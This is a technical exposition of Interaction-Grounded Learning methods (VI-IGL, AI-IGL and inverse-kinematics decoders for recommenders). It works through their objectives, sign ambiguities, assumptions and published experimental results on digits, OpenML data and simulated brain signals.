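Hu and colleagues turned the independence assumption itself into a training objective. Their method, *Variational Information-based IGL* (VI-IGL), uses *mutual information*, written $I(u;v)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. *Conditional* mutual information, $I(u;v \mid w)$, measures what they still reveal about each other once $w$ is known. If feedback depends only on the reward, then $I(y; x,a \mid r) = 0$. The reward $r$ is hidden, so Hu and colleagues look for a decoded reward $r_\psi$ that can take its place:

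$$\min_\psi \; \Bigl\{ I(y;\,x,a \mid r_\psi) \;-\; \beta\, I(x,a;\,r_\psi) \Bigr\}.$$

The conditional information penalizes any link between feedback and the context–action pair that the decoded reward does not explain. Suppose a decoder in the humming game marks rounds as good at random, regardless of the sound. Among the rounds it marks as good, hums still follow matching digits and clicks still follow mismatches, so the penalty is large. If a decoder instead marks exactly the hums as good, each group contains only one sound, so the sound gives no further information about the thought or the digit and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for a decoder that marks exactly the clicks as good, so this objective has the sign ambiguity too.

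The other term, weighted by $\beta$, is a bonus for decoded rewards that vary with the context and action. Hu and colleagues added it to stop the decoder from fitting noise in the feedback. If the decoder sees only the feedback, however, the penalty and the bonus measure the same thing, because

$$I(y;\,x,a \mid r_\psi) = I(y;\,x,a) - I(x,a;\,r_\psi),$$

and the decoder has no influence on $I(y;x,a)$. With exact calculation, then, the choice of $\beta$ makes no difference to which decoder is best. Hu and colleagues prove a matching result: when some decoder can bring the penalty to zero, the best feedback-only decoder does so for any $\beta$.

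Exact calculation isn't possible for images or brain signals, so VI-IGL estimates each information term with a second network, a *critic* $T$:

$$I(u;v) = \max_T \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[T(u,v)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[e^{T(u,v)}\bigr] \Bigr\} + 1.$$

(The paper leaves out the $+1$, which doesn't affect the solution.) The critic is trained to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones, and the better it can do so, the more information the variables share. For the penalty, the program shuffles feedback only among rounds with the same decoded reward. Training is a min-max problem because the critic maximises its ability to spot the swaps while the decoder minimises it. The bonus has its own critic. After training, the program checks the decoder's sign as the 2021 method does, then trains a policy on the decoded rewards with an ordinary bandit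 method.

Neither VI-IGL nor the 2021 objective can establish that the hidden variable is what the person values. Suppose people raise their voices whenever a smart speaker plays loud music, whether or not they like it, and that random actions seldom lead to loud music. The variable "loud music is playing" then satisfies every condition on the reward, so the speaker would learn to play loud music.

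### What the VI-IGL experiments found

On clean digit feedback, VI-IGL reached 81.6% accuracy with $\beta = 10$, level with the 2021 method, but only 55.7% with $\beta = 0$. Since $\beta$ shouldn't matter in theory for a feedback-only decoder, the improvement probably comes from easier training or better estimates. Accuracy fell to 69.7% at $\beta = 5$ and 72.7% at $\beta = 20$, and someone without any known rewards can't measure accuracy to find the best value.

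VI-IGL still outperformed the 2021 method on contaminated feedback when Hu and colleagues raised the share of replaced images from 10% to 20% and 30%.

| Replacement image depends on | VI-IGL, 20% replaced | 2021 method, 20% replaced | VI-IGL, 30% replaced | 2021 method, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 68.8% | 18.5% | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| Reward and action | 64.1% | 15.1% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
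| Reward and context | 62.7% | 21.0% | 51.4% | 24.6% |
| Reward, action and context | 62.8% | 17.2% | 50.3% | 18.5% |

The standard deviations for VI-IGL here are between 16 and 24 points over 16 runs, so a single run could turn out very well or very badly. Hu and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from training several networks at once and from sensitivity to the starting point.

Some arithmetic suggests that the 2021 objective can cope with noise. In the mildest condition, a tenth of the images are replaced. A decoder that accepts only images of a 1, paired with a policy that is always right, scores about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The replaced images can add at most 0.1 to the score of any other pair, so matching 0.81 takes at least 0.71 from the untouched rounds, which requires a policy that is right about 89% of the time. With enough data and a perfect policy available, maximising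 the objective would therefore still give a good policy. The 2021 method's accuracy in this condition was between 15% and 25%, so it must have failed mostly because its search didn't find the maximum.

The comparison with the 2021 method is also in some doubt. Hu and colleagues list that method's clean-data accuracy as 82.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. This matches the published 2021 result, although they describe using two-layer networks and Xie and colleagues used linear models. If they copied the result, then no clean run shows that their own version of the older method trained properly. The results are good evidence that VI-IGL tolerates moderate noise on this task, but weaker evidence that the older method can't.

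### Removing the action and context beforehand

When feedback also depends on the action or context, one option is to subtract the average effect of each condition first and then apply a reward-only method. Neuroimaging researchers use the same subtraction. It is called *regressing out* the condition, and the signal that remains is the *residual*.

In the original guessing game, suppose each recording is the sum of a digit effect $g_a$, a reward effect $d$ that appears only after right guesses, and noise. If the machine is right in a share $\rho_a$ of the rounds in which it shows digit $a$, the average recording for that digit is $g_a + d\rho_a$. Subtracting it leaves

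$$y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid a] = d\,(r - \rho_a) + \text{noise}.$$

The digit no longer has an effect. If every digit is right a third of the time, the residual depends only on the reward, as the method requires.

If success rates differ between actions, the subtraction creates a new trace of the action in the residual. Suppose the person thinks of 8 half the time and of 7 and 9 a quarter of the time each. Under random guessing, a wrong 8 then leaves a residual of $-d/2$ on average and a wrong 7 leaves $-d/4$, although the person reacted to both mistakes in the same way. In a news feed, the regression can erase the very difference the feed was meant to learn, because a story that everyone likes and a story that nobody likes both have an average residual of zero. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, call the part of a signal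 that relates both to the target and to the unwanted variable "confounded signal", and regression removes it along with the rest.

Regressing out the context and action jointly is even worse. In the guessing game, the thought and the displayed digit together determine whether the guess is right, so subtracting the average recording for each combination of the two removes the whole reward effect and leaves only noise. The regression has to treat the context and the action as separate, additive effects so that the effect of a match between them remains in the residuals.

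Subtracting averages also leaves every other kind of dependence in place. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which two variables are each the product of a shared variable and separate noise. Both average zero whatever the value of the shared variable, so regressing on it changes nothing. The residuals are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because both tend to be large when the shared variable is large. Similarly, if a brighter display makes a brain recording noisier without shifting its average, the size of the residual still carries information about the brightness.

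Regressing out the action can even make it easier to decode. Suppose the feedback is a reaction time in whole seconds, with an average of 4.2 after a 7 and 4.6 after a 9. Subtracting these averages turns a reaction of 5 seconds into 0.8 after a 7 and 0.4 after a 9, so a flexible decoder can identify the digit from the decimals. Hamdan, Love and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Confound-leakage* (2023) by regressing out of bank data the variable they then tried to predict. A small decision tree scored 0.75 before the regression and 0.98 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they first shuffled the features, so that there was nothing left to learn, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

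They call this an extreme case, since an unwanted variable is rarely identical to the target. In IGL it is close to the usual case, because the worry is that a decoder might recover the action that the regression was supposed to remove. Across ten benchmark data sets, decision trees improved after the regression on eight and neural networks on seven, while a linear model got worse, as it should. A linear decoder like the one Xie and colleagues used is therefore safer after linear regression than the networks in VI-IGL. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, regressing out sex, age and education slightly improved the prediction of cognitive test scores, which seems to be a milder case of the same problem.

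The shuffling test can also be used in IGL, without knowing the rewards. One shuffles the feedback among the rounds, regresses out the action, and trains a classifier to predict the action from the residuals. Accuracy above chance means there is leakage. Accuracy at chance is less conclusive, because Hamdan and colleagues also built an example of leakage that ordinary shuffling did not detect.

The choice of data for the regression also matters. Snoek and colleagues tried to predict people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they regressed out brain size on the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts, accuracy was too low, and in some simulations it was below chance. Repeating the regression within each split removed the bias. A practitioner who cleans IGL feedback should likewise estimate the averages on the training rounds only and subtract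 those same averages from the test rounds.

Checking whether the cleaning has worked requires a test of conditional independence, and Shah and Peters prove that such testing can be impossible. If the variable held fixed is continuous, any test that keeps its false alarm rate below a chosen level detects real dependence no more often than that level. If the variable takes only two values, one can run an ordinary independence test within each group. So if the reward is either right or wrong, the earlier check, which looks for traces of the action among rounds with the same known reward, also works on cleaned feedback. If the reward is a degree of satisfaction on a continuous scale, no such check is valid without further assumptions about how the feedback arises.

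## Feedback that also carries the action

The learner can avoid the risk of subtracting the action's trace from the feedback by comparing only rounds in which it took the same action. Any difference in feedback between those rounds can't be due to the action. Xie and colleagues built their 2022 algorithm, *action-inclusive IGL* (AI-IGL), on this idea.

The algorithm assumes the reward-and-action structure, $y \perp x \mid a, r$. The feedback can therefore depend on the displayed digit and the judgement in any way, and the reaction to a wrong 7 can even be identical to the reaction to a right 9.

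### How the 2021 objective fails

The 2021 method maximises the decoded value of a policy minus that of random answers. Xie and colleagues show with a small example that this can go badly wrong. There are ten contexts and ten actions, both numbered from 1 to 10, and an action is right when its number matches the context. The feedback is

$$y = (a + r) \bmod 10,$$

so a wrong answer returns the action's own number and a right answer returns the next number up. Anyone who knows the action can read off the reward at once. The 2021 decoder sees only $y$, and a feedback of 5 could mean a wrong 5 or a right 4.

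A policy that is always right receives each of the ten feedback numbers equally often. Random answering does too, because a 5 follows a wrong answer of 5 in 9% of rounds and a correct answer of 4 in 1%, for a total of 10%. The two policies therefore have the same decoded value under every decoder, so the perfect policy scores 0, while worse policies score much higher.

| Policy | True success | Decoder outputs 1 for | Decoded value | Decoded value of random answers | Score |
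|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | Any set of numbers | Same as random | Same as policy | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Answers 1, or 2 when 1 would be right | 0% | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The paper pairs the constant policy with a decoder for the number 2 and reports a score of 0.9. That pair actually scores $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, but the decoder for the number 1 gives 0.8, so the conclusion still holds. No combination of policy and decoder scores above 0.8, so a policy that is never right can reach the maximum.

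Showing the action to the decoder isn't enough to fix this. The correct solution then scores $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, but the policy that always answers 1 gets the same score if its decoder ignores the feedback and outputs 1 whenever the action is 1. The objective compares policies that take different actions, so a decoder can score well just by detecting the action.

### A separate loss for each action

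AI-IGL therefore trains a predictor $f$ and a decoder $\psi$ on one action at a time, for example on all the rounds in which the machine showed a 7. Both output a number between 0 and 1. The loss for action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_a(f,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[(f(x,a) - \psi(y,a))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[(f(x,a) - \psi(y,a))^2\bigr].$$

A shuffled pair joins the thought from one round that showed a 7 to the reaction from another.

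Multiplying out the squares simplifies the loss. Shuffling changes which thought goes with which reaction, but it doesn't change the thoughts or the reactions themselves. The averages of $f^2$ and $\psi^2$ are therefore the same in both terms and cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_a[f\psi] - \mathbb{E}_a[f]\,\mathbb{E}_a[\psi]\bigr) = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(f,\psi).$$

The best pair is the one whose outputs rise and fall together most strongly.

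The independence assumption now connects the covariance to the reward. Among rounds that showed a 7 and had the same reward, the thought gives no information about the reaction, so $f$ and $\psi$ don't covary. All their covariance must come from the difference between right and wrong rounds. Let $\rho$ be the share of these rounds in which the 7 was right. Let $\Delta f$ be the predictor's average output in right rounds minus its average in wrong ones, and let $\Delta\psi$ be the same difference for the decoder. Then

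$$\mathcal{L}_a = -2\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta f\,\Delta\psi.$$

The loss is lowest when both functions separate right guesses from wrong ones as widely as they can. A decoder that detects the displayed digit gives the same output in all these rounds, so its separation is zero. A decoder that detects the person's tiredness also has zero separation, as long as tiredness is unrelated to whether the guess was right.

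The factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ is largest when the action is right half the time. It is 0 when the action is always right or always wrong, and then every predictor and decoder has a loss of 0. If everybody likes a story, for example, the data about that story can't show how people express liking it.

With three digits and random guessing, $\rho = 1/3$. A perfect predictor outputs 1 when the person is thinking of 7, and a perfect decoder outputs 1 when the reaction means "right". Their covariance is $1/3 - 1/3 \times 1/3 = 2/9$, so the loss is $-4/9$. Counting disagreements directly gives the same number.

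| Predictor | Decoder | Disagreement on real pairs | Disagreement on shuffled pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 4/9 | −4/9 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0 | 4/9 | −4/9 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1 | 5/9 | +4/9 |
| Correct | Always 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always 0 | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder can be perfect even if the predictor is poor. Suppose again that the recording of the thought doesn't distinguish an 8 from a 9. In rounds that show an 8, the best predictor outputs 1 for anything except a 7. Its output averages 1 in right rounds and 1/2 in wrong ones, so $\Delta f = 1/2$ and the lowest possible loss is $-2/9$ instead of $-4/9$. The decoder that reaches this loss still reads either every reaction correctly or every reaction backwards.

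Xie and colleagues compare their loss to the one in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a blurred one. The image loss squares the product of the outputs for mismatched pictures, which stops the outputs from growing without limit. AI-IGL's loss has no such square, so doubling the outputs of both functions would quadruple the covariance without improving the decoder. An implementation therefore has to keep the outputs between 0 and 1.

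### Settling the sign for each action

The correct pair and the fully reversed pair have the same loss, so AI-IGL tests each digit's decoder on random guesses. A correct decoder marks 1/3 of the guesses as right and a reversed one marks 2/3, so AI-IGL flips any decoder that marks more than half as right.

The baseline can be a different policy for each action, and it can be a good policy instead of a bad one, as long as the user knows which it is. The baseline also has to take the action often enough to give a reliable average.

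Suppose the person thinks of 8 in 60% of rounds, so a randomly displayed 8 is right 60% of the time. The rule would then flip a correct decoder, and the machine would count an 8 as a success exactly when the person had another digit in mind. A user who knows that 8 is a favourite can reverse the rule for that digit. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using only data sets in which no label made up more than half of the examples.

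Noisy feedback can also make the check fail. Suppose a person hums after 90% of right guesses and 45% of wrong ones, and is otherwise silent. The best available decoder treats a hum as a success. It marks $0.9 \times 1/3 + 0.45 \times 2/3 = 60\%$ of random guesses as right, so the rule wrongly flips it, and more data will not help. One fix is to find a second policy known to do better than random guessing at choosing when to show a 7. A decoder that is not reversed will give that policy a higher average reward on its 7s than it gives random guessing, even if the decoder makes many mistakes.

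### The algorithm and its guarantee

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect rounds with random actions.
2. For each action, take the rounds that used it and fit the predictor and decoder with the highest covariance.
3. Average each decoder's output over the baseline policy's choices of that action, and flip the decoder if the average is on the wrong side of one half.
4. Label every round with its decoded reward.
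5. Train a policy on the labelled rounds with an ordinary contextual bandit method.

The averages in step 2 must cover only the rounds with the action in question. The paper's formula for finite data, read literally, averages over all rounds and counts those with other actions as zeros. In the three-digit game, two functions that always output 1 would then score $1/3 - 1/9 = 2/9$, while the correct pair would score $1/9 - 1/81 = 8/81$. The proofs use the covariance within one action, so this error doesn't affect them, but someone who copied the formula into code could end up with a useless decoder.

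Besides the independence assumption, the guarantee requires three things of each action:

- The decoders under consideration include one that reads every reward without error, together with its opposite. The reward itself may still be a matter of chance, because the decoder only has to recognise what happened.
- Some predictor has a separation of at least $\Delta_{\mathcal{F}} > 0$, which means that the context must carry some information about whether the action will succeed.
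- The baseline's success rate differs from one half by at least $\eta$, in a known direction.

With $n$ rounds and enough data to settle the signs, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, with high probability,

$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_{\mathcal{F}}}\sqrt{\frac{K^3 d}{n}}\right) + \varepsilon_{\text{CB}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how many predictors and decoders the learner chooses from, and $\varepsilon_{\text{CB}}$ is the error the bandit method would make even with the true rewards.

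The bound implies that the data needed for a given accuracy grow with the cube of the number of actions. One factor of $K$ arises because a learner that answers at random picks each action in only one round out of $K$. The other two arise because an action is right in only about $1/K$ of those rounds. This makes the covariance about $K$ times smaller, and measuring something $K$ times smaller takes $K^2$ times as much data. Going from 3 digits to 30 would multiply the requirement by 1,000, compared with 10 for a typical bandit method that sees the reward. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be lower. Xie and colleagues note that the bound improves by a factor of $K$ if each action has its own model.

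The amount of data needed to settle the signs is also of order $K^3$, and it grows further as $\eta$ shrinks.

### Why a reward needs its label

The contrastive step comes from research on *latent states*, the hidden conditions that generate observations. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the video game Minecraft, where a player sees images but the underlying state is a position on a grid. The paper's algorithm, HOMER, learns to tell real transitions (an observation, an action and the next observation) from mismatched ones after reducing each observation to one of a small number of codes. As a result, images that lead to the same places and can be reached from the same places tend to receive the same code.

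An earlier method, in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019), represents a hidden state by the probabilities of what came just before it. Both methods can find the states without observed rewards.

AI-IGL treats the reward as a hidden state with two values and the feedback as the observation that this state produces. HOMER requires that two different states never produce the same observation, and AI-IGL likewise requires that, for any one action, a right and a wrong outcome never produce the same feedback.

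HOMER and AI-IGL differ in how they use the codes afterwards. HOMER can label the kitchen "state 1" and the hall "state 2" or the other way round, because it later observes rewards and attaches them to whichever code it used. In IGL the hidden state is itself the reward, so swapping its two values turns the best policy into the worst. This is why AI-IGL needs a baseline and HOMER doesn't. Like HOMER, the image method of HaoChen and colleagues leaves the meaning of its features open, and it uses labelled pictures to train a classifier on top of them.

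When the reward has only two possible values, one fact about each action is enough to tell which value is which. Three values can be labeled in six ways, and knowing that random answers do badly isn't enough to determine which labeling is correct. Xie and colleagues left rewards with more than two values to future work.

Maximizing the covariance can also erase differences in how satisfied people are. The covariance is linear in the decoder's output, so it is highest when that output is 0 or 1. The best decoder outputs 1 for every reaction that goes with an above-average prediction from $f$. Mild approval and delight can therefore both become 1, and training a policy on those labels would not favor delight over mild approval.

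### Tests on classification data

Xie and colleagues ran their main test on 271 classification data sets from OpenML, a public collection. The learner saw an example, chose a label $a$ at random, and received the pair $(a, r)$ as feedback, with nothing to identify $r$ as the reward. The comparison bandit observed the reward directly. All the methods used linear models, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

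| Method | All 271 data sets | The 83 with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| AI-IGL | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Best constant label | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The 2021 method did worse than always giving the most common label, as the ten-action example would suggest. AI-IGL came within about eight points of the bandit on the large data sets, but across all the data sets it beat that baseline by only ten points.

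The results for individual data sets show where it performs poorly. The third and fourth columns below are estimates that assume one random answer for each training example.

| Examples | Labels $K$ | Rounds per label | Of which right | Bandit | AI-IGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| 70,000 | 10 | 6,300 | 630 | 83.5% | 80.8% |
| 150 | 3 | 45 | 15 | 89.0% | 37.7% |
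| 20,000 | 26 | 690 | 27 | 53.9% | 11.4% |
| 416,188 | 355 | 1,100 | 3 | 28.3% | 2.1% |
| 108,000 | 1,000 | 97 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.4% |

In the last row, random answers are so rarely correct that most labels never succeed, and a label that never succeeds provides no signal for the contrastive loss.

Xie and colleagues tested fifteen properties to see which best predicts whether AI-IGL will reach at least 70% of the bandit's accuracy. The best was the number of examples per label. Below about 1,000 examples per label, the results varied a lot, and the best predictor there was how cleanly a single input feature separates the labels.

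More than twenty of the 271 data sets have exactly 150 examples and three equally common labels, so they may be versions of the same data. On these data sets, which lower the overall average, AI-IGL's average accuracy ranged from 17% to 52%, while the bandit's ranged from 80% to 89%. Individual runs differed by far more than a small test set would explain. An average of 17% is well below the 33% expected from guessing, so some runs must have learned to avoid the right answer, probably because a decoder was reversed.

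AI-IGL also fell further behind on large data sets where the bandit did badly. Xie and colleagues take a low bandit score as a sign of noisy labels and say it is unclear whether the extra loss is unavoidable. Their bound partly explains the loss, because $\Delta_{\mathcal{F}}$ is small when the context predicts success poorly, and halving $\Delta_{\mathcal{F}}$ quadruples the data required.

This test made the decoding about as easy as possible. Once the action is fixed, the feedback takes only two values, $(a, 0)$ and $(a, 1)$. Random answers are usually wrong, so counting how often each value appears and calling the rarer one "right" would recover the rewards almost perfectly, even from 45 rounds per label and without looking at the contexts. The small data sets therefore contained enough information, but AI-IGL's training failed to extract it. The test shows that the algorithm can handle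 feedback that carries the action, but not that the contrastive loss was needed.

The contrastive loss should be needed when something other than the reward causes most of the variation in the feedback. If a tired person reacts differently from an alert one, sorting the reactions to a 7 into two groups might separate tired reactions from alert ones. The contrastive loss would ignore tiredness, because tiredness is unrelated to what the person was thinking of. None of the classification tests included such a disturbance.

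A test with images was somewhat harder. After each guess at a handwritten digit, the learner received a picture of another digit. This digit was three higher than the guess if the guess was right and three lower if the guess was wrong, wrapping around at 10. A picture of a 9 therefore means "right" after a guess of 6 but "wrong" after a guess of 2.

| Feedback | Bandit | AI-IGL | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
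| Picture depends on guess and reward | 87.6% | 83.6% | 9.2% |
| Picture depends on reward only | 87.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

For anyone unsure whether their feedback carries the action, the second row shows that allowing for an action effect that wasn't there didn't make the results worse with this much data. It probably would with fewer rounds or more actions, because AI-IGL has to learn each action's decoder from a fraction of the data.

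### Simulated brain signals

The brain version of the guessing game is closer to the applications that motivated the algorithm. Xie and colleagues simulated a scan of a small block of the parietal cortex, a region that helps process numbers. Each recording contained 64 measurements.

| Method | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-IGL | 89.1% | 76.6% | 64.3% |
| 2021 method | 32.6% | 33.8% | 33.3% |

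The results varied a good deal around these averages. The standard errors for AI-IGL are about four points over 20 runs, so single runs typically landed 16 to 19 points from the average. The 666 rounds also include only about 220 for each digit, and the machine is right in about 74 of those 220.

Accuracy fell quickly with noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from misread reactions, because it included no bandit that observed the reward directly. Some of the drop may come from the sign check, which noise can make fail even when the decoder is oriented correctly.

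The simulation also builds in the assumption that the algorithm needs, because its feedback had no component that depended on the imagined digit. A real person might still be holding the imagined digit in mind while judging the guess, and then the feedback would carry the context too. This is a serious possibility because the same brain region processes numbers in both phases. A first experiment with real people could ask them whether each guess was right and test whether the reaction still reveals the imagined digit when the displayed digit and the answer are held fixed.

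Recent work on teaching robots through brain signals mostly avoids the problem by training the decoder on labelled data first. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a pretrained decoder to estimate the probability that an observer sees the robot's action as a mistake, and adds this estimate to an ordinary task reward. The success rate on a manipulation task was 22% without the brain signal, 37% with the signal weighted at 0.3, and 14% with it weighted at 0.5. These differences are weak evidence because results varied so much between attempts, but they suggest that relying too heavily on a decoder can lower the success rate even when the decoder was trained on labels.

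Labelled training has its own drawback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), many earlier systems of this kind are hard to deploy widely because they need calibration for each user or a decoder that keeps adapting during use. AI-IGL would remove the need for labels, but its user would still have to sit through several hundred guesses, most of them wrong.

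### Extensions since 2022

Hu and colleagues compared VI-IGL only with the 2021 method, so their results don't show whether it would beat AI-IGL. They suggest extending VI-IGL to feedback that always depends on the action. One way would be to replace their penalty with $I(y; x \mid a, r_\psi)$, which measures how much the feedback still reveals about the context once the action and the decoded reward are known. Under AI-IGL's assumption, a correct decoder would bring this to zero, but so would a decoder that is reversed for some actions, so the extension would still need a separate sign check for each action.

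Most other extensions, such as Zhang and colleagues' 2024 method and its 2026 extension, let the feedback depend on the context instead of the action. They suit a news feed whose readers express themselves in different ways, but they don't allow for a brain signal that reflects the displayed digit.

A brain implant for many users would have both problems, since brains differ and each brain also responds to the display. If the user's identity is known, the designer can run AI-IGL separately for each person. The algorithm would then compare only rounds with the same user and the same displayed digit, while the digit the user imagines would still vary between rounds, as the contrastive loss requires. However, every new user would have to supply enough rounds to train a decoder for every action.

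## Feedback that differs from user to user

AI-IGL compares reactions from different rounds, so a reaction to a given action has to mean the same thing for every user. News feed readers don't meet that condition, since some click on nearly everything and others click only on what they love.

Suppose two people take turns at the guessing game. Carla hums after a right guess and clicks her tongue after a wrong one. Dev taps the table after a right guess and whistles after a wrong one. Among the rounds that showed a 7, the correct solution pairs a predictor for "this person is thinking of 7" with a decoder for "a hum or a tap". The two agree in every round, and each outputs 1 a third of the time, so their covariance is $1/3 - 1/9 = 2/9$. A predictor for "this is Carla" and a decoder for "a hum or a click" also agree in every round, but each outputs 1 half the time, so their covariance is $1/2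 - 1/4 = 1/4$. The second pair scores higher, so AI-IGL would learn to recognise Carla instead of right guesses.

If Carla and Dev used the same two sounds with opposite meanings, a decoder that received only the sound couldn't interpret it. Also giving the decoder the context wouldn't help, because its output could then match the predictor's perfectly if both simply identified the player.

Running AI-IGL separately for each person would avoid the problem, but a recommender system may hear from a given user only once. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues concluded in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a September 2022 workshop paper, that the objective can't rely on mismatched pairs of contexts and feedback. The learner has to get its information from each round separately.

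### Predicting the action

They instead guess, within a single round, which of the $K$ stories the system probably showed, given the reader and the reaction. They call this *inverse kinematics*, after the robotics problem of working out which movement put an arm where it is. Under the reward-and-context structure, $y \perp a \mid x, r$, the reaction can help with this guess only through the reward. A pleased reaction suggests that the system showed a story this reader tends to like. The guess compares only stories that the system could have shown the same reader, so different readers never have to express the same reward in the same way.

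The probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose the system picks stories uniformly at random, and let $R(x,a)$ be the expected reward of story $a$ for reader $x$. Then

$$P(a \mid x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{P(y \mid x,a)}{P(y \mid x)}, \qquad P(y \mid x,a) = R(x,a)\,P(y \mid x, r{=}1) + \bigl(1-R(x,a)\bigr)\,P(y \mid x, r{=}0).$$

If the feedback reveals the reward without error, one of the two terms on the right is zero for any given reaction. What remains is proportional to $R(x,a)$ after good feedback and to $1 - R(x,a)$ after bad feedback. With $S(x) = \sum_{a'} R(x,a')$, and with a correct decoder $\psi(x,y)$ that outputs 1 for good feedback and 0 for bad, the two cases combine into

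$$P(a \mid x,y) = \psi(x,y)\,\frac{R(x,a)}{S(x)} + \bigl(1-\psi(x,y)\bigr)\,\frac{1-R(x,a)}{K-S(x)}.$$

The probabilities of the individual reactions cancel, so the formula depends only on how often a reader likes each story, not on whether they show approval by clicking, commenting or scrolling past slowly.

Suppose a reader has five candidate stories. One pleases them 90% of the time and each of the others 10%, so the success rates sum to 1.3. Before any feedback, each story has a probability of 0.2.

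| Story | Success rate | Probability after good feedback | Probability after bad feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 0.9 | 0.9/1.3 = 0.69 | 0.1/3.7 = 0.03 |
| Each of the others | 0.1 | 0.1/1.3 = 0.08 | 0.9/3.7 = 0.24 |

In practice the learner doesn't know these numbers, so it trains a classifier on random rounds to predict the story from the reader and the reaction. The classifier's outputs estimate the posterior. To decode a round, the learner takes the estimated probability of the story it showed and compares it with a threshold, such as 0.4.

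| Story shown | Reaction | Probability of that story | Decoded reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Good | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Best | Bad | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | Good | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | Bad | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The rule makes only one kind of mistake, which occurs when a poor story happens to please the reader. The rule then attributes the good reaction to the best story instead of the one on the screen, and the learner records a failure. Random play therefore has an average decoded reward of 0.18, against a true average of 0.26. The decoded reward of the best story is still exactly right.

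Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is enough to find the best policy. No policy's decoded value exceeds its true value, and the two are equal for the best policy. The policy with the highest decoded value therefore has a true value at least as high as the best policy's.

The proof covers only the top choice. If a second story pleased the reader half the time, its probability after good feedback would be $0.5/1.7 = 0.29$, still below the threshold, so its decoded reward would be 0, the same as for a story the reader almost never likes. This is a limitation for a feed that shows several stories at once.

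### Where to put the threshold

Maghakian and colleagues set the threshold at twice the prior, which is $2/K$ when recommendations are random. They assume that more than half of random recommendations earn a reward of zero. When the reward is zero, no story's probability can then exceed $(1/K)/(1/2) = 2/K$, so a higher probability means the reward was not zero.

This assumption determines the sign of the decoded reward, as the baseline policy does in AI-IGL. If it is false for some reader, the decoder mistakes that reader's disappointment for success. Suppose someone likes four of the five stories 90% of the time and the fifth only 10% of the time. The values for good and bad feedback in the posterior table then swap, so the fifth story has a probability of 0.69 after *bad* feedback. A policy trained on these decoded rewards would show this person the one story they dislike. The assumption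 is more likely to hold when candidates are drawn from a broad pool, since most people ignore most of what is in it.

The rule can also be too strict. A good reaction to the best story passes only if that story's success rate is more than twice the average of all $K$. With rates of 0.6 for one story and 0.3 for each of the other four, the posterior of the best story after good feedback is 0.33, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so every round decodes to zero.

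Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold at $\theta/\alpha$, where the rates sum to at most $\alpha$ for any reader and the best story has a rate of at least $\theta$. For this reader, $\theta = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 1.8$ give a threshold of 0.33, while bad feedback can't push any story's probability above $1/(K-\alpha) = 0.31$, so the rule now works, but only narrowly. However, the designer must know $\theta$ and $\alpha$ for people whose rewards nobody has observed. The cautious choice of $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = K/2$ sets the threshold back to twice the prior.

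All of this assumes random recommendations, which a company with a working feed won't want to make for long. Suppose the feed already shows the best of five stories 80% of the time. That story's prior is 0.8, so the test would require a probability of 1.6, and no reaction could pass it. Maghakian and colleagues correct for this by weighting each round by $1/(K P(a \mid x))$ when they train the classifier. A round showing the best story gets a weight of 0.25, and a round showing any of the other four, which each appear 5% of the time, gets a weight of 4. The classifier then learns what it would have learned from random recommendations, although the rarely shown stories contribute few rounds and a lot of noise.

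### Indifference and anger

A model with only two reward values can't distinguish anger from delight, and either can push a story's probability above the threshold. In a simulation with three kinds of outcome, Maghakian and colleagues found that the model with two reward values switched back and forth between maximising satisfaction and maximising dissatisfaction.

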